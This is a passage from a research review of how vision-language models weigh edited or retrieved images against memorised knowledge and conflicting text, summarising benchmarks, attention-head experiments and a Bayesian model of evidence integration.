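Making a model follow the image is harder than making it ignore the image. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the image heads threefold in nine models, but this corrected only 12–33% of the answers that had come from memory.

Ortu and colleagues argue that these heads matter only when image and memory conflict, because reducing the heads' attention to the image didn't change accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that removing the heads weakened the correct word about as much when the image showed what the model expected as when it didn't. The heads therefore seem to be part of how the model normally answers from an image. The POPE result may have differed because the heads help the model name what is visible, which a yes/no answer doesn't require.

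### Edited pictures in SegSub

In *KOALA*, an earlier version of the SegSub paper, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) edited images from WebQA and two other question sets to create three kinds of conflict. They use "counterfactual" more narrowly than usual, for images that no longer contain the object in the question.

| Conflict | Edit | Right response | Models without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
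| Parametric | New colour or shape for the object | The new colour or shape | Gave the original answer about 20% of the time |
| Counterfactual | Object removed | Say that the image doesn't show the answer | At most 30% right |
| Source | Object changed in one of two images | Say that the question can't be answered | Under 1% right |

Carragher and colleagues conclude that vision-language models, unlike text models, mostly withstand conflicts between an image and what the model has memorized. When two images disagreed, the models picked one of the two answers at random.

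The 20% figure is weak evidence about memory, because nobody checked whether the models remembered the original colours. A model that doesn't remember the colour of a particular roof can only read it from the picture. Two people also checked a sample of the recoloured and reshaped images and found that only 76% matched their new labels. If the old colour was still visible in some of the others, a model that reported it correctly would be wrongly counted as answering from memory. The result for Qwen2-VL-7B may instead understate its reliance on memory, because the researchers also used that model to filter the images and kept only those in which it detected the change.

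Models were worse at noticing that an object had been removed from a photo when the rest of the picture contained more clues to what it had been. After the researchers erased a bat from a photo of a child in a field, ChatGPT said that no object was clearly visible in the child's hands. After the same edit to a photo of a baseball player in a full stadium, it said that he was holding a bat.

Fine-tuning on the edited images helped with missing objects but hardly changed the rate of original answers, which fell by 4% for Phi-3 and not at all for Qwen2 and LLaVA. The fine-tuned Qwen2 also declined to answer 80% of questions that came with an unrelated, unedited photo, so it hadn't simply learned to detect traces of editing. With two images, however, the fine-tuned models declined too often, even when the images were the originals and agreed, and their accuracy on those questions became extremely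 low.

### Checking what the model expected

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Insight Over Sight*, checked the models' expectations directly. They generated 374 images of unlikely scenes, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen. Without showing the images, they asked nine models whether each scene was possible according to common sense. The share of "no" answers ranged from 80.5% for GPT-4o to 99.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. When the models received the images, about 20% of their answers still came from memory.

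That average hides a large effect of the question format. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the image.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 73.3 | 92.5 | 88.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered correctly when asked what the waitress was doing in the kitchen. But when asked whether she was signing a bill, it wrongly said "no" for 43.6% of such scenes. It could evidently recognise the scenes, so poor vision doesn't explain the errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a question states an unlikely scene outright, models reject it before they have used the image properly. However, a general tendency to say "no" would produce the same errors, because the right answer here is "yes" and the answer expected from memory is "no".

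Asking the models to reason step by step made this worse. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 73.3% to 43.6%, and Liu and colleagues found that models often used the reasoning to make the scene fit common sense. Adding the sentence "Please focus on the visual information" raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's accuracy to 85.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 74.9% to 75.9%.

MMKC-Bench, Jia and colleagues' benchmark of photos with false texts, counts a model as relying on memory if it keeps the answer it gave before it received the false text. But that answer can come from looking at the photo, as when the photo shows an "OK" gesture and the false text calls it a rejection. Ortu and colleagues would say that a model that keeps its answer in this case follows the image.

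On Jia and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its first answer 81% of the time when the text misnamed the pictured thing, and 71% of the time when the text misdescribed a gesture, action, emotion or symbol. For facts that the photo doesn't show, such as a birth year, it kept its first answer only 50% of the time. The paper's AAAI 2026 conference version adds Gemini 2.5 Pro and again reports an overall preference for memory, but it defines memory the same way.

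### How strong the expectation is

Models have stronger expectations about some things than about others. Vankadaru and DuTell measured this by comparing the scores of the remembered word and the image's word without the image. They then blurred the image or added noise to it, and fitted the model

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{memory wins})} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c,$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, $\pi$ the strength of the expectation, and $c$ a constant. For blur of width $\sigma$, the clarity is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. A positive $a$ means that clearer images win more often, and a positive $b$ means that stronger expectations make them win less often.

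Both weights were clearly positive in ten of the eleven open-weight models. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, the effect of the expectation was uncertain. In LLaVA-NeXT, $b$ was 0.19, so when $\pi$ rises by 1, the odds that the model follows the image fall by about 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the image more often when it was clearer.

The expectation itself appears to change the models' answers. When Vankadaru and DuTell added a phrase before the sentence to strengthen or weaken the expectation, the answers of three LLaVA models shifted in the predicted direction. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes a similar test with 500 pairs of prompts across five models. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but created different expectations. Weakening the expectation could change a model's final answer even when its answers to separate questions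 about the visible evidence stayed the same.

However, clarity and expectation together explained only 3–10% of the variation in Vankadaru and DuTell's results (measured as deviance on images not used in the fit), so they can't reliably predict what a model will do with a particular picture.

### What is shown and what is usually true

"What colour is the strawberry?" is ambiguous when the picture shows a blue one. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) separated the two meanings by asking five models either what colour a recoloured object was in the picture or what colour such an object usually is. The models were right about the visible colour at least 86% of the time, but about the usual colour only 17.7–55.7% of the time. With the original pictures, they were right about the usual colour more than 90% of the time, so they knew it but often gave the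 colour in the picture instead when the object was recoloured.

Lietzow and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model had answered both questions correctly. Removing a small set of attention heads, 2.5–4.8% of the total, changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. They conclude that models report what is visible by default and need these heads to answer from memory.

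This conclusion may not hold for other kinds of fact. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models on 3,049 counterfactual images. The models relied more on the image for colour and size, but more on memory for the number of parts, relative weight and surroundings. For example, when asked how many legs a five-legged horse had, they tended to answer "four".

Li and colleagues also paired each image with a sentence stating the same thing, such as "The horse has 5 legs". Given either the image or the sentence as evidence, each model had to answer once using only that evidence and once ignoring it. Under the first instruction, the models assigned a higher probability to the answer that matched the evidence than to the other possible answer in 73.9% of cases when the evidence was a sentence, but in only 45.7% when it was an image.

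The published averages also let us work out how often the instruction made a difference, in percent:

| Evidence | Followed both instructions | Favoured the evidence both times | Favoured memory both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 14.7 | 31.0 | 54.2 |
| Sentence | 43.4 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

Replacing the image with a sentence roughly halved the cases in which the model favoured memory regardless of the instruction. The share in which it always favoured the evidence hardly changed. So models are better at using a sentence than an image when instructed to, and about equally good at ignoring either when instructed to. This means they don't simply rely on sentences more than images.

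This comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer while the image may require counting or inference. For example, a model has to interpret a balance scale to judge from a picture that a pencil is heavier than a basketball. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text result as an upper limit. Fine-tuning the models on images about surroundings raised the share of cases in which they followed both instructions from 14.7% to 52.7%. The models also improved on colour, and the gains were smallest for counting and weight.

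### Whether the model can detect the change

Small edits to images produce some of the highest rates of answers from memory. VLMBias is a benchmark of subtly altered images, such as a chicken with three legs or a modified brand logo. According to a *Literature Review* of the benchmark, leading models were right on only 17% of its questions on average and gave the usual answer 75% of the time. The models in VLMBias might simply have missed the change, since an extra leg takes up little of a picture, whereas SegSub's recoloured objects can be large.

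Li and colleagues tested this with altered animals from the same benchmark, using three small models that scored near zero on these pictures. They trained an image generator to redraw a picture using only a model's final-layer image tokens. They trained it only on ordinary images, so it couldn't have learned to add extra legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures, and 93.4–97.8% had the altered number. The altered leg count had therefore reached the models' final layers. But a specially trained generator may extract details that the model can't use when it answers.

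*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that showing the original image beside the edited one often improved accuracy and reduced answers from memory, for example on questions about counts and layouts. It didn't help with questions about whether an object was present, possibly because the original image cued the model's memory of the object.

Whether a model follows an image or its memory depends most on the part of the image that contradicts the memory. Vankadaru and DuTell found that models favoured the image less when only the contradicting object was blurred, while greying out an area of the same size elsewhere had almost no effect. When the whole image was heavily blurred, restoring just the object raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models they tested. Sharpening the object in an already clear image didn't raise that share.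 A retrieval system that stores small, compressed pictures could therefore make its models answer from memory more often, but enhancing pictures that are already clear is unlikely to make them rely on memory less.

### From a supplied image to a retrieved one

The model processes an image the same way whether a researcher or a search engine put it in the prompt. But the questions in most of these tests are about the picture itself, while in retrieval they are usually about the world, with the picture as evidence. A picture of a blue strawberry is poor evidence about strawberries in general, so a model that still answers "red" may be judging it correctly. But a recent photo of a repainted roof is good evidence about that roof, so a model that gives the old colour is making a mistake.

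Many of the test images are also implausible, like the incoherent passages that Xie and colleagues criticised in text-only tests. A real photo that contradicts a model's memory is more likely to show something ordinary, such as a renovated building or a new logo.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested three LLaVA models on real photographs, using yes/no questions from the NaturalBench benchmark. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photo contradicted the answer the model gave without it. But that answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no", not knowledge about the thing in the photo. Unlike in the strange images, the object in the question also didn't matter more than the rest of the picture, so not all the findings from those images apply to real photographs.

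Retrieved images also arrive in groups, often with captions and distractors. SegSub comes closest to this with its pairs of conflicting images, and the models chose between the two at random. MMKC-Bench also imitates retrieval, but its false claims are in the text. A closer test would use things whose appearance has actually changed, such as repainted buildings. Researchers would first check what the model remembers about each one, then show the model a recent photo among ordinary search results and ask what that thing looks like now.

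## Retrieved text and images that disagree with each other

A search engine can return a photo of a town hall with a green roof and a passage that calls the roof red. The model may also remember the roof's colour, so an answer of "red" could come from either the passage or memory. Researchers can't tell which unless they have first checked what the model answers without the photo or the passage.

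Most of the evidence on conflicts between text and images comes from experiments that don't use retrieval. Researchers usually take a question about a picture, add a false text, and count how many answers match the text and how many match the picture. Some conclude that models rely on text too readily, and others that models often follow the image.

### Text against pictures in four tasks

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe "blind faith in text". They tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photos, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites. For the first three kinds of image, GPT-4o wrote two similar short descriptions, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. For the websites, the false text was HTML code containing another company's name, a trick that phishing sites use to avoid detection.

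The models answered from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both, with a warning that the text might contain errors. The text preference ratio covers only the questions on which the first two answers differ. If $p_{txt}$ is the share of these on which the final answer matches the text-alone answer, and $p_{img}$ the share on which it matches the image-alone answer, then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{p_{txt}}{p_{txt} + p_{img}}.$$

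The table gives the ratio in percent for five of the models when the text was false.

| Model | Photos | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B can fairly be described as having "blind faith" in text, but Claude Sonnet can't. On photos, false text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.2%. These models date from around 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

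The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. On photos, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29%, yet false text lowered its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%. If it had only switched to the text's answer on 29% of questions, its accuracy would have been about 61%. So about 10 points of the loss probably come from answers that matched neither source.

Larger models followed false text somewhat less. The ratio on photos fell from 85.5% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to 67.6% for the 34-billion-parameter version. Instructions about which source to focus on had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt said to focus on the text and 14.2% when it said to focus on the image. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-alone answer and unsure of their image-alone answer, and to follow the image when the reverse was true.

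In one test, which resembles a failed search, Deng and colleagues used keywords to find passages that matched the question but had nothing to do with the photo. The closest matches influenced the answers most, and Molmo-7B-D's ratio for them was over 10%. A passage can therefore affect the answer just by being on the same topic as the question.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 71.3% when photos came with false descriptions. When the descriptions were correct, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also made less use of correct text.

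Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they train on far more text than images. They support this with a theorem that puts an upper limit on a model's expected error. With $N$ text-only training examples and $M$ that include images, the limit for questions with images contains the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{cross},$$

where $\varepsilon_{cross}$ is an error that arises between the two kinds of data. The term is large when $N$ is much larger than $M$. But a higher limit doesn't have to mean a higher error, and a model that makes more errors with images won't necessarily choose the text when the two conflict. The theorem is therefore only weak support for the explanation.

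### False statements from the user

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested false text from the user. They started with 920 multiple-choice questions about photos that all 11 models had answered correctly. In the next message, the user insisted on a wrong answer by repeating it, arguing for it, claiming expertise or using emotional language. After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

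After reading misleading messages, GPT-4o mini kept 16.3% of its right answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the messages, kept 84.6%. The kind of message that misled a model most depended on the model. GPT-4o kept 26.4% of its right answers after plain repetition and 79.6% after a false argument, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 81.8% after repetition and 42.6% after a false argument.

These results are a poor guide to how models use retrieved text. A model that gives in to an insistent user may be deferring to the user rather than preferring text to images, and models using retrieval aren't usually told that their last answer was wrong. The researchers also chose the wrong option that the models were most confident in on average, which made the false answer unusually easy to accept.

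A false statement can influence a model even without any argument for it. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models with about 7 billion parameters first had to count the objects in a photo correctly. The researchers then asked them to describe one to five more objects than the photo contained, such as "the four waterlilies" when there were three. With two to four objects in the photo, the models usually kept to the true number, but about 20–40% of the descriptions repeated the false one. With more than four objects, this share approached 80–90%, and models would describe 59 cats in a photo of nine.

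The models were also less confident in larger counts when the prompt contained no false number. This suggests that a model is more likely to accept a false number when its own count is uncertain, although the correlation was modest in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak in the third (0.10).

The researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of three heads in one model and ten in each of the others with average values, the share of answers repeating the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share giving the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. The copying probably comes from the language model, because Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which use the same language model but different vision encoders, had five of their ten most influential heads in common, including the top two. However, the false number was part of the instruction, and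 these heads may matter less when the false statement is in a retrieved passage.

### Tasks and models that favour the picture

In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found strong preferences for the picture in some cases and for the text in others. They took pictures and texts that led to the same answer, altered the text to conflict with the picture, and gave both to five models. Their bias score is the percentage of answers that match the picture minus the percentage that match the text. It ranged from −74.4 for Qwen2-72B judging statements about where objects are in photos to +56.8 for GPT-4o mini finding the roots of polynomials.

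These extremes come from different models on different tasks, so they don't show how one model changes as a task gets harder. But within some tasks, the models did rely more on the picture as problems got harder. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, they tended to follow the written table of connections if the network was small, but most relied entirely on the drawing if it had 32 or more connections. With polynomials, they strongly favoured the formula at degree 1 and increasingly followed the plot from degree 2 upwards.

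"Harder" here may mostly mean harder to solve from the text. The plots marked the roots in red, so a model could read them off, while the formula required a calculation. Each model's accuracy with only one source partly supports this explanation. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the unaltered text.

| Task | Model | Text alone | Picture alone | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial roots | GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 96.8 | +56.8 |
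| Polynomial roots | Llama-3.2-90B | 31.6 | 16.7 | −29.4 |
| Positions of objects | Qwen2-72B | 97.5 | 30.6 | −74.4 |
| Positions of objects | GPT-4o | 98.8 | 67.7 | +6.9 |
| Convex or concave function | GPT-4o | 94.1 | 92.5 | −65.2 |

In the first three rows, the model followed the source it could use more accurately. GPT-4o's results don't fit this pattern. It slightly favoured pictures for object positions, although it was much more accurate with text, and it strongly favoured text for convexity, although it was almost equally accurate with both.

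A model can also report the conflict instead of choosing one source. Pezeshkpour and colleagues told the models to answer "mismatch" if the sources disagreed, and tested them on equal numbers of matching and conflicting pairs, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o was right 87.3% of the time on convexity and 67.6% on networks. Qwen2-72B scored 50.1% and 52.7%.

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired each image with a false caption, such as a photo of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either what the caption said or what was in the image. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the pictured object when asked about the caption. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photos, Qwen2.5-VL was right about the image 91.7% of the time and about the caption 86.0% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a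 set of tiny images, it was right about the caption 98.3% of the time but about the image only 34.5% of the time.

The models had processed both sources, since simple classifiers could recover the caption's label and the image's label from the models' later layers and detect that the two disagreed. Hua and colleagues then sorted the final-layer vectors into groups of similar prompts. If the groups matched the image labels better than the caption labels, the model tended to report the image, whichever source the question asked about. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how much better the groups matched the requested source's labels than the other source's.

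They also found attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that affect which source the model reports. Amplifying some heads made it report the image more often, and amplifying others made it report the caption more often. A third group, which they call router heads, promoted whichever source the question was about. Multiplying the output of one router head by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5%, and on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 92.3%, but lowered it on captions about the colour of a bird from 78.1% to 73.2%. So the head usually helps, but it can't overcome a strong preference by itself. In ordinary retrieval, the user rarely says which source to report, so such heads may have less effect.

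### A rule that separates evidence from weight

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman try to reconcile these findings in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. Research on human perception has found that when two senses conflict, people tend to rely more on the more reliable one, as an ideal Bayesian observer would. Barua et al. test whether a similar rule predicts how a VLM answers when a text $t$ supports one answer, $a_T$, and an image $v$ supports another, $a_V$.

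They measure the model's preference, given the question $q$ and both sources, as

$$s_J = \log P(a_T \mid q, t, v) - \log P(a_V \mid q, t, v).$$

The two answers are equally likely if $s_J$ is 0, and the text's answer is about 2.7 times as likely if $s_J$ is 1. The researchers average the log-probabilities over each answer's tokens so that long answers don't score worse just for being long.

By Bayes' rule, the preference is the sum of the evidence and what the model believed beforehand. The first assumption is that the model treats text and image as independent evidence about the answer. The evidence then splits into two parts,

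$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has only the question. To find $e_T$, the researchers give the model the question and the text, measure its preference again, and subtract $\pi_0$. They find $e_V$ in the same way with the image. It is usually negative, because the image favours the other answer.

The second assumption is that a model may give each source more or less weight than this rule requires. The final formula is

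$$s_J = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0.$$

The only fitted parameters are the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, which are constant within each combination of model and dataset. $e_T$ measures how much the text changes the model's output when there is no image, and $\beta_T$ measures how much of that effect remains when there is one.

### Testing the rule on damaged inputs

Barua and colleagues used 2,765 examples about scanned documents, photos and real-world scenes, with the false texts for the documents and photos taken from Deng and colleagues. They blurred each image to one of six levels and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each text, also in six steps, which gives 36 combinations. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted the model's preferences on new examples from the other 25, in which both were damaged.

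The rule explained 80–86% of the variation in preferences for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma-3-4B. A simpler rule, in which the model follows whichever source it is surer of, explained only 45–61%. The models therefore seem to combine the two sources rather than pick one. The first rule without its fitted weights explained 48–72%. Letting the strength of one source change the influence of the other hardly improved the predictions.

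The weights also transferred to new kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the texts to support their answers less and less clearly. The old weights explained almost as much of the variation as newly fitted ones, at most 2 points less.

Barua and colleagues' rule can predict how a model will combine two sources once we know how it responds to each one separately. It predicted far more than Vankadaru and DuTell's formula, which is based on image clarity and expectation, partly because Barua and colleagues measure each source by its effect on the same model and question. However, their rule can't predict how the model will respond to each source separately.

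### Following the text while giving the image more weight

One example from the real-world scenes pairs a picture of a green traffic light with a text that says all the lights are red. On undamaged examples of this kind, Qwen3.5-4B had average values of $e_T = 4.77$, $e_V = -1.65$ and $\pi_0 = -0.10$. Its fitted weights were $\beta_T = 0.477$ and $\beta_V = 0.707$. For an example with exactly these average values, the formula gives

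$$s_J = 0.477 \times 4.77 - 0.707 \times 1.65 - 0.10 \approx 2.27 - 1.17 - 0.10 = 1.00.$$

The probability of the text's answer is then $1/(1+e^{-1.00})$, or about 73%. The model follows the text even though it gives the image about 1.5 times as much weight, because the text's evidence is nearly three times as strong. If both weights were 1, $s_J$ would be about 3.0 and the probability of the text's answer would be 95%.

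With the same text, the formula implies that the model would favor the image once the image's evidence exceeded about 3.1 (2.17 divided by 0.707), well below the text's 4.77. A clearer photo could therefore reverse the model's preference without any change in its weights.

In all four models and on all three datasets, the average evidence from the undamaged text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image, as expected, because the text states its answer while the model has to interpret the image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight than text on every dataset. Gemma-3-4B weighted text and images about equally or modestly favoured text, yet it followed text more often than either of those models. A model can therefore rely heavily on text without giving it much more weight than images.

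The same reasoning could explain why GPT-4o mini preferred the polynomial plots, which showed the answer more directly than the formulas did. Checking this would require measuring $e_T$ and $e_V$ on those problems. Convexity would be a good test case, because GPT-4o strongly preferred text there even though its accuracy was nearly the same with either source.

### What the evidence terms may hide

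The rule doesn't fully rule out "blind faith in text", because $e_T$ depends on how readily a model accepts written claims. A model that accepts any claim will have a large $e_T$ even for poorly supported ones. The weights capture only how that trust changes when an image is also present. One way to separate trust from content would be to attribute the same text to a reliable and an unreliable source and measure how much $e_T$ changes.

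The images were also less effective than the texts at supporting their intended answers. For the real-world scenes, the four models preferred the text's answer in 92–96% of examples when given only the text, but preferred the image's answer in only 69–80% when given only the image. In the remaining 20–31%, the models didn't prefer the image's answer even without the false text, so there was no such preference for the text to override.

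In addition, $s_J$ compares two answers that the researchers supply, whereas a user reads an answer the model writes. When the models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their consistent choices agreed with the sign of $s_J$ 75–82% of the time. That agreement is high enough to study general patterns but too low to predict a particular reply.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) provides separate evidence that models are better at using text than images to reject a false claim. Lyu, Shi and Wang inserted one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour, at the start of the written reasoning of ten models. On questions about natural scenes that the models could otherwise answer, they still reached the right answer 50% of the time with the image and 86% of the time with a written description in its place. The gap was smaller for charts (69% and 79%) and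 mathematics problems (78% and 87%).

A neutral sentence in the same place left 94% of the answers about natural scenes right, so the interruption alone wasn't the main cause. Even on questions that they had answered with more than 99% probability, the models recovered from the false claim only 47.5% of the time. This may still be consistent with the Bayesian rule, because a probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, and the average false text in the traffic-light dataset supplied evidence of similar strength. But Lyu and colleagues placed the false claim in the model's own reasoning, where it may have had more influence than in a retrieved document.

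### Position among mixed documents

A document's position in the prompt also affects whether the model uses it. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested four models with one gold document and two distractors. In separate tests, the documents were text passages, charts, or image-paragraph pairs. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and document type, accuracy was lowest when the gold document was in the middle. With image-paragraph pairs, for example, GPT-4o scored 75.6% when the gold pair came first, 70.2% when it was in the middle, and 74.6% when it came last.

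The researchers' results give little support to their conclusion that position matters more when text and images are mixed. GPT-4o's accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 10.7 points for charts, 5.7 for passages and 5.4 for mixed pairs. In the three open-weight models, the difference was larger for mixed pairs than for passages, but by no more than about 1 point, which is similar to the variation between runs. The three tests also used different datasets.

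The number of documents had a clearer effect. With 20 charts instead of 3, the gap between the best and worst positions rose from 3.2 to 13.7 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 10.7 to 15.2 for GPT-4o. Some increase would happen by chance, because the gap will usually be larger among 20 positions than among 3, but chance is unlikely to explain all of Qwen2-VL-7B's increase.

The documents in these tests didn't contradict each other, so the results show where a model can best use evidence, not whether it prefers text or images. When text and images did conflict, Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more if it came before the image. With rendered passages, many models instead followed whichever source came last.

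### Agreement with memory

Only one of the studies of conflict measures the model's preference without either source on all its questions.

| Study | Question asked with neither source | Other protection against agreement with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | No | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | None |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | No | Five false numbers for each photo |
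| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Science questions only | None on the other tasks |
| Hua and colleagues | No | Random false captions |
| Barua and colleagues | Yes | The formula includes the prior preference |
| Lyu and colleagues | No | Same false claim against image and text |

The missing control matters less in two of the studies, because agreement with memory can't explain much of the tendency to follow the text there. One used five different false counts of the same waterlilies, and a model's expectation can match at most one of them. The other used randomly chosen captions, which will rarely match what the model would have guessed.

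This problem is more serious for the −74.4 score in *Mixed Signals*. All the original statements about the photos in that task were true, so the image always supported "true" and the altered text always supported "false". Given only the photo, Qwen2-72B was right 30.6% of the time, which suggests that it often answered "false" by default. The score counts such an answer as following the text, even if the text had no effect.

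The check on the science questions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed questions that could be answered correctly from the wording alone. This removes cases where the model's guess matches the picture but leaves cases where the guess matches the false text. The remaining questions may therefore make models appear to favour text more than they do.

Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong answer that the models already found most plausible, which made the false text more likely to match the models' expectations. Deng and colleagues tested three models on photo questions with an unrelated passage and no photo. GPT-4o was still right 18.7% of the time and Molmo-7B-D 35.4%, so guesses often agree with the image. There is no corresponding figure for how often guesses agree with the false text.

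Barua and colleagues partly fill this gap, because they measured prior preferences with many of the same false texts. On the document and photo questions, the average $\pi_0$ was between −0.55 and +0.69 across the four models, while the average $e_T$ was between 3.7 and 12.0. Agreement with memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the text's influence in those models. It could still matter in individual examples, especially for Gemma-3-4B, whose prior preferences varied widely.

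These questions are mostly about details of a particular picture, such as an invoice number, that a model is unlikely to have memorized. The researchers measured prior preferences but didn't vary them independently of the evidence. To test a conflict among memory, text and images, they could choose facts that a model reliably gets right from memory, such as the colour of a famous building, and supply a passage and a photo that disagree. Memory would support the passage in half the cases and the photo in the other half.
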